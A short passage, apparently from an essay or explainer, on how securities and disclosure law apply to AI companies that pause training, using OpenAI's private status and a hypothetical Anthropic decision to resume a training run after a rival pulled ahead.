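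OpenAI is not publicly traded. The anti-fraud rule still applies when it sells shares privately, but the company has to disclose less than a listed company does, and it has no daily share price that would fall if a statement turned out to be false.

Disclosure laws can reveal why a company paused because they can force it to hand over internal messages, though probably years later. They also discourage companies from inventing a pause. They do less to make a pause last, since securities law punishes deception, not a change of mind. If Anthropic honestly planned in November to wait until its security was good enough, then decided in January not to wait because a rival had pulled ahead, it could start the training run, though it would probably have to be careful how it described the decision.
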